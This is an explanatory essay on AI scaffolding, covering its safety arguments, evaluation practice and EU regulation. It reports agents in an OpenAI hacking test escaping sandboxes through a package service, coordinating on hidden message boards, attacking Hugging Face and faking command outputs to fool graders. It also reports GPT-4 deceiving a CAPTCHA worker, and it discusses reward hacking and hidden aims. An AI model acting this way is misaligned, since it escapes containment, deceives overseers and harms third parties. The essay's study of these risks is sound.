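WebGPT had access to the live web both in training and in use, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues described how a version that could might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it as a reliable-looking source. The model would not learn this by imitation if no human demonstrator did it. But if the model ever did it by chance, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior, because a convincing reference earns a higher score.

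Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be "very low", for two reasons. It could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. A capable enough system might use those actions to affect the world in other ways, but WebGPT seemed far from able to do so. Because the second reason weakens as models improve, they wanted more capable models to face a higher burden of proof for safety before getting web access, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which could catch early signs of a model exploiting its access.

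Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to an outside environment could look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited ReAct to research environments and Wikipedia, and kept dangerous actions out of the action space. The model could not edit Wikipedia, and its purchases in WebShop involved no real money. Because that last protection came entirely from the environment, a scaffold that sent the same purchase command to a real shop would spend real money without any change to the model's weights.

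Zeng and colleagues were more concerned about who might build such systems. They had built theirs by connecting existing models, with little computing power and no training, and others could do the same for unintended purposes. They wrote that this "should be carefully monitored over time", but did not suggest who should monitor it.

### Abilities and access

These concerns can be put together into a general argument:

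1. To cause a particular harm, a system needs certain abilities, such as finding a flaw in a program, and certain access, such as a connection to the computer that runs it.
2. A model that only returns text has no such access, and it may lack some of the abilities.
3. A scaffold can supply what is missing after the model's release, at low cost.
4. A test of the model alone can therefore understate the risk of the systems people build with it.

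Tools are the obvious way to supply access. A scaffold can also add to a model's abilities just by calling it many times. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 1% of its attempts. An evaluator who lets it try ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no success. But a scaffold that makes 300 attempts and checks each one will find a working attack about 95% of the time. Checking is easy here because an attack on software either works or doesn't. Successes would be harder to identify for a task such as writing a persuasive letter.

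A basic scaffold takes little work to build. In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, whose evaluation team later became METR, describes writing "a small amount of code" to make a language model act more like an agent that can run programs. Her team wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Polu's 2022 web-search app was a similarly small project.

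### Weak models, narrow permissions and fixed weights

The third step does not hold for every model. ReAct, for instance, made small PaLM models worse at answering questions. A test that finds a weak model harmless in a scaffold may therefore be correct, but it provides little evidence about the next model, which a developer can often put into the same scaffold with minor changes. Auto-GPT kept losing track of its goals in 2023, but in 2026 models did well on programming tasks in a loop no more elaborate than Auto-GPT's.

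A scaffold's builder normally cannot give a model access that the builder does not have. Connecting a model to a search engine is easy, but connecting it to a chemistry laboratory requires a laboratory. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it loses that control once people can download the weights.

A builder can also use the scaffold to restrict the model, as both Nakano and Yao did. How much this helps depends on whether the commands do only what the builder intended. In the bakery example, the `lookup[...]` command was meant to read the stock figures. If the scaffold passed the model's text to the database unchanged, a model that knew the database's query language could write a request that deleted the records. A weaker model might never discover that it could do this. Nakano and colleagues' two reasons for confidence in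 WebGPT therefore depend on each other, because the same permission can allow a capable model to do more than a weak one.

Finally, a model's weights limit what a scaffold can achieve with it. If p is zero in the formula above, extra attempts don't help. Zeng and colleagues found that the visual detail in their captions depended largely on what the vision model could detect, however well GPT-3 wrote. The weights also affect what a model tends to do, so two models of similar ability may behave very differently with the same tools.

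### Steps that people can check

Scaffolds arguably also make AI safer, because they break the work into steps written in ordinary language. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that anyone could inspect WebGPT's whole browsing process, which made its answers much easier to understand than GPT-3's. Zeng and colleagues described the text passing between their models as an "interpretable window" that even non-experts could use. In the AI Chains study, participants found a chain more transparent than a single prompt.

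Ought developed this into an argument about how to train and build AI systems. Reppert and colleagues contrasted outcome-based training, which rewards a model for good results, with process supervision, in which the model works through steps that people can understand and check. They saw two dangers in rewarding only results.

One danger arises in tasks whose results are hard to judge. The quality of a long-range forecast depends on its evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and people may need to act on it long before they know whether it was right. A model trained to produce forecasts that people rate highly may learn to make them look systematic while they get worse in ways that nobody can easily measure. A second danger is that the model learns to exploit its raters' mistakes and biases. In the extreme case, it behaves well throughout training while hiding its real aims and abilities, then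 acts on them once it is in use.

One of Ought's experiments shows how readable steps can help by revealing what a final score alone would not. The team wrote a program that followed their own reasoning to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. It listed the groups of patients in the trial and asked whether any of them had received a placebo. It also tried to answer the question from each paragraph separately, then combined the answers. The program was far more accurate than Ought's original two-step chain, but the record of its calls showed that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph method. Whenever the method based on patient groups identified a possible placebo group, it also decided that the patients might have known which group they were in, and ended up unsure.

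However, the program's developers checked the steps, and they always had the correct answers. The experiment does not show whether a supervisor could find a bad step in a forecast with no answer key. Checking steps is also labour-intensive. Reppert and colleagues cite a study of maths problems by Uesato and colleagues (2022), in which feedback on each step improved the reasoning but required more human labelling than feedback on answers.

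### Christiano's case for language model agents

In 2023 Paul Christiano made a similar case for agents built from language models. He wanted researchers to share what they knew about the abilities and limits of these agents, even if that sped up their development. One reason was that he considered such agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

Christiano argued that an agent such as Auto-GPT pursues a goal one step at a time, taking steps that the model predicts a person would approve of. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score, so there is less room for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Better scaffolds would also let people get the same usefulness from weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive their developers.

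He also saw a danger in neglecting agents. If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on scaffolds, a modest later investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it down by half a day later, since the easy improvements would already have been made. If a later day is worth v times as much for safety as a day now, the net benefit is

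0.5v − 1,

which is positive only when v is greater than 2. Christiano put v at about 2 for technical research, often more, and thought it was higher for policy. He leaned towards thinking that better agents were good on balance, but said he would hesitate to speed them up on purpose.

He was much more confident about sharing information. Developers who underestimate their models may take too few precautions, or wrongly assume that a model cannot recognise a test or undermine human control. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

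### Objections to the safety case

Critics replied that agents would not stay as Christiano described them, because developers would train them end to end with rewards for completing long tasks. This would move the planning out of readable steps and into the weights, and it would bring back a score for the agent to exploit. Christiano thought such training would make little difference to performance. The critics were closer to what happened, since reinforcement learning on whole tasks has become a standard way to train agents. Christiano's claim about agents assembled from readable parts may still hold, but it applies to fewer of the agents people now use.

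Another objection is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In the WebShop example, the model wrote that a pack of six was suitable and then chose the pack of sixteen. Reppert and colleagues accepted that if a model writes its reasoning and its answer in the same call, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. As a partial remedy, they proposed that one call write the reasoning and a second call answer from that text, without other information that would let it solve the task directly. The answer must then depend on the written reasoning. But this doesn't explain why the first call wrote what it did, and if the first call left out an awkward fact, the second could not recover it.

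A scaffold that makes an agent easier to check may also make it more capable. Ought's developers used their display of calls to improve accuracy, and someone with harmful aims could use the same software to debug an agent. Christiano had counted faster progress as a real drawback, so he and his critics mainly disagreed about how large it was and whether the resulting agents would be readable.

### The Hugging Face break-in

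In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, an incident the company called a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some tasks were impossible. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents could install software packages through a shared internal service that had internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another on this service, and also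 used it to reach the internet.

Three outside researchers examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.)

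The agents divided up the work and shared their findings. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own test results, because the information would help the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time, though they did not test this with further experiments.

A test of one isolated agent would therefore have understated what the group could do. But the general argument assumes that a person supplies the missing access after a model's release, whereas these agents obtained it themselves during a test, starting from permission to install packages. Nakano and colleagues had considered this possibility too remote for WebGPT.

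The motive also resembles the one in their Wikipedia example. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many could already work out the secret strings by cheating, but they believed a grader would check their method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

#### The model and the safeguards

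About 95% of the agents involved used the internal model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the weights mattered a great deal, although the split also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the computer system became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training had reinforced this behaviour, much as Nakano and colleagues had feared.

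The software around the models also affected the risk. OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, to find out what the models could do. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how readily a model would attack the computer systems around it during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions could cut the rate of such attacks by a factor of more than 100.

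This is strong evidence that the same model can be far more dangerous in one system than in another, but a lower attack rate may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If the safeguards cut the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, the expected number of attacks in 30,000 runs falls from 300 to three. If those three agents can leave messages for others, more may join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the Hugging Face attack began, over 90% took part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

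#### Missed warnings

The people who could have stopped the test were also part of the system. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

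In early July the agents' activity caused the package service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and by 8 July the agents had made another board. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

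#### What the written reasoning revealed

The incident somewhat supports the view that written reasoning helps with supervision. Agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised. OpenAI had software that reads such reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

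The record of the agents' actions was less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as though it ran a different command, or had altered the result. All the cases they found were small trials. Where the agents explained themselves, they wanted to fool the automated grader and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. An agent trying to deceive a human reader might have behaved differently.

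The evidence was also hard to review. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

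## How tests and laws treat scaffolding

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let Beth Barnes's evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The model was ineffective at this, although in one task it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which had a longer context and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to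 test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

Another outside tester gave GPT-4 five chemistry tools: a scientific paper search, a molecule database, a web search, a tool that checked what a supplier sold, and a chemical synthesis planner. With these, the tester found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless choice, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful AI systems in context, because people use them together with other tools and organisations.

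### Tests by AI companies

OpenAI ran similar tests on a later model, GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model, with suitable tools, completed some steps of the self-copying tasks but never a whole task in 100 trials. A hundred failures don't rule out a success rate of 2% or 3%, which a scaffold could exploit by retrying.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, using the best public scaffolds of the time, and it solved 19% of the tasks. Such a score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because someone may soon write a better scaffold.

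Anthropic's 2023 safety policy made some allowance for scaffolding. According to Davidson and colleagues, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. The 10% threshold partly accounts for scaffolds that simply retry a task.

Later company frameworks mentioned scaffolds more directly. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 called for tests to use suitable scaffolding, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 called for the best available scaffolds and treated the results as a lower bound on what a model could do. Anthropic's fixed deadline is an advantage,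 because OpenAI's rule depends more on the company noticing that scaffolds have improved.

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the clause on scope still lists the two separately after this year's amendments. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A product that combines such a model with a scaffold is a system.

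The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as addition and multiplication).

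Adding a tool to a finished model doesn't change that total, and fine-tuning the model to use the tool barely raises it. If a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and fine-tuning adds 1%, the new total is 9.09 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

One of the combinations that Davidson and colleagues studied, GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold, beat GPT-4 on a programming test. They cite common estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-4 but not the scaffolded GPT-3.5.

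However, the threshold only creates a presumption. The Act also covers models whose capabilities prove high enough in technical evaluations, and the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. These routes could cover a smaller model that became dangerous with the right scaffold, but only after someone had noticed it. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody knows which scaffolds people will build.

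Scaffolds matter once a model is in the systemic-risk group. The Act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm that can spread through the products others build on a model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to evaluate such models with scaffolding and tools like those expected in use, and to match the methods that relevant attackers could apply. The Act's chapter on *General-purpose AI models* requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

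Under the Act, scaffolds mostly don't affect which models need this testing, but its Code takes them into account during the testing itself. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations may therefore never undergo the tests that would have shown what it could do with tools.

### Separate duties for models and systems

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. A program that sorts CVs with a weak model can therefore face stricter rules than a general-purpose agent with a much stronger one, even if the agent can run any command on a computer.

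The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems based on a general-purpose model "where the model and the system are developed by the same provider", or by companies in the same group. The exceptions include systems in regulated products and some used by police, courts and banks. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

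| | General-purpose models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | The model's provider | The system's provider, with some duties for organisations that use it |
| What makes the rules stricter | High capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly the intended use |
| Who enforces the rules | The Commission, through its AI Office | The AI Office if one company made both model and system, with exceptions; usually national authorities otherwise |

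If a company sells its own model in its own scaffold, the AI Office can usually examine both. If a start-up builds a scaffold around another company's model, a national authority usually supervises the start-up while the Commission supervises the model's developer. Both regulators could then miss a danger that comes from the combination, although the amended Act requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office.

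For now, EU regulators can enforce the rules that depend on training compute but not most of those that depend on what a finished system is for. Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that the rules for models became enforceable on 2 August. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments.

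### Planning for scaffolds that don't exist yet

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best available tools, prompts and scaffolds, and treat the results as a lower bound. They also proposed that developers watch how customers use a model, and that governments regulate later enhancements as well as large training runs.

The second proposal leads to a safety buffer, which means restricting a model before its score reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose that level is 60% on some test, and each doubling of training compute adds 4 points. If later enhancements could be worth a 20-fold increase in compute, they would add

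4 × log₂ 20 ≈ 17 points,

and the developer would have to act at 43%. If they could be worth only a fivefold increase, it could wait until about 51%. Davidson and colleagues did not know whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling, so they could not say how large a buffer should be. A large one would also restrict models that never become dangerous.

They thought that developers who monitored their models closely might need smaller buffers and less exhaustive tests. A company can analyse customers' inputs and the model's outputs, then limit certain features or the number of calls. But it can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. Even before then, a scaffold can split a harmful task into calls that each look harmless.

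The fourth proposal is hard to carry out because many more people can enhance a model than can train one. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much, or less than $5,000 for a model of that size, and a scaffold for a frozen model needs no training. A government could find large training runs by tracking who has large numbers of AI chips, but this would not reveal someone adding tools to a released model. Davidson and colleagues left open how regulators could find dangerous enhancements quickly or stop people from using them.

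Their first proposal also has a practical limit, because nobody can test every scaffold. A scaffold with seven parts and only three versions of each part has 3⁷, or 2,187, possible combinations. Testing each on 100 tasks would take 218,700 runs for a single model.

A developer can still test a few good scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the scaffold customers will have to measure how a model will usually perform, and take the best result from several scaffolds to measure the most it can do. However, the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.5 points too high. This error is on the cautious side in a safety test but misleading in a ranking.

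### Disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks are not a valid way to compare models unless the scaffold is public. They want every benchmark result to come with a "Harness Card" covering seven subjects:

- the environment and limits on steps
- the tools
- what goes into the prompt
- the loop and its rules for retrying
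- the records it keeps
- how it checks the output
- permissions and points where a person must approve an action

They also recommend either running all models in one specified scaffold or varying both models and scaffolds. The smallest useful experiment of the second kind runs two models in each of two scaffolds, to show whether changing the scaffold helps both models equally.

Zhang and colleagues tried a larger version, with three models, three scaffolds and 100 software repairs. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed commands or check the model's work. The improved scaffold retried failed commands and selected relevant material for the prompt. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded, averaged over two runs.

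| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Scores differed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in different scaffolds, and by 2.5 to 5 points when different models ran in the same scaffold. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

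The study's design largely explains that ratio. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public ranking, then compared a deliberately bare scaffold with a much fuller one. They do not claim the ratio would hold elsewhere, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability.

In six of nine possible cases, two models swapped places when the scaffold changed. Three of these swaps depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. With so few attempts, most of the swaps could be due to chance. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on them, though. If two models are three points apart and a different scaffold can add eight points to either, readers need to know which scaffold each one used.

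One objection is that a single standard scaffold would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but point out that any standard design will suit some models better than others and would hide gains from better scaffolds. Another objection is that customers buy the model and scaffold together, so separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree this is true of products, but reply that people read most rankings as rankings of models.

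The number of runs needed is a more serious difficulty. A card is easy to fill in, but a reader can't work out from its description of a scaffold how many points the scaffold added. Measuring that for the nine combinations in the table took 1,800 attempts, compared with 300 for running each model once in one scaffold. There is also no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are, so a developer could satisfy the two-by-two design with a pair that hardly differ.

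Companies also compete on their scaffolds and may not want to describe them fully. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from picking the scaffold that makes its model look best.

### Keeping scaffolds secret

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that protecting scaffolds from theft may be as important as protecting weights, although people discuss it much less. They mention that the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

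In their view, the harm from a leak depends on how closely the scaffold fits one model. A thief who takes a closely fitted scaffold without the model, or the model without the scaffold, gets less than the full performance. A leak is more dangerous if the scaffold works well with any model, because it could improve many models. A company could make its scaffold depend on online tools that only legitimate organisations can use, so that a stolen copy would not work by itself.

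The comparison with weights is weaker for general-purpose scaffolds. Replacing weights means paying for a training run, while good open-source scaffolds are free, and models can now write scaffolds themselves. Many programming scaffolds also run on the customer's own computer, which makes them hard to keep secret. Secrecy probably makes more sense for a specialised scaffold, such as one that helps a model find and exploit software flaws, if rebuilding it would take scarce expertise.

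A detailed Harness Card would also help a competitor or an attacker copy the design. A company could publish a summary and give the details only to evaluators and regulators. In the EU, the AI Office can already order companies to explain the systems it supervises and provide access to them.
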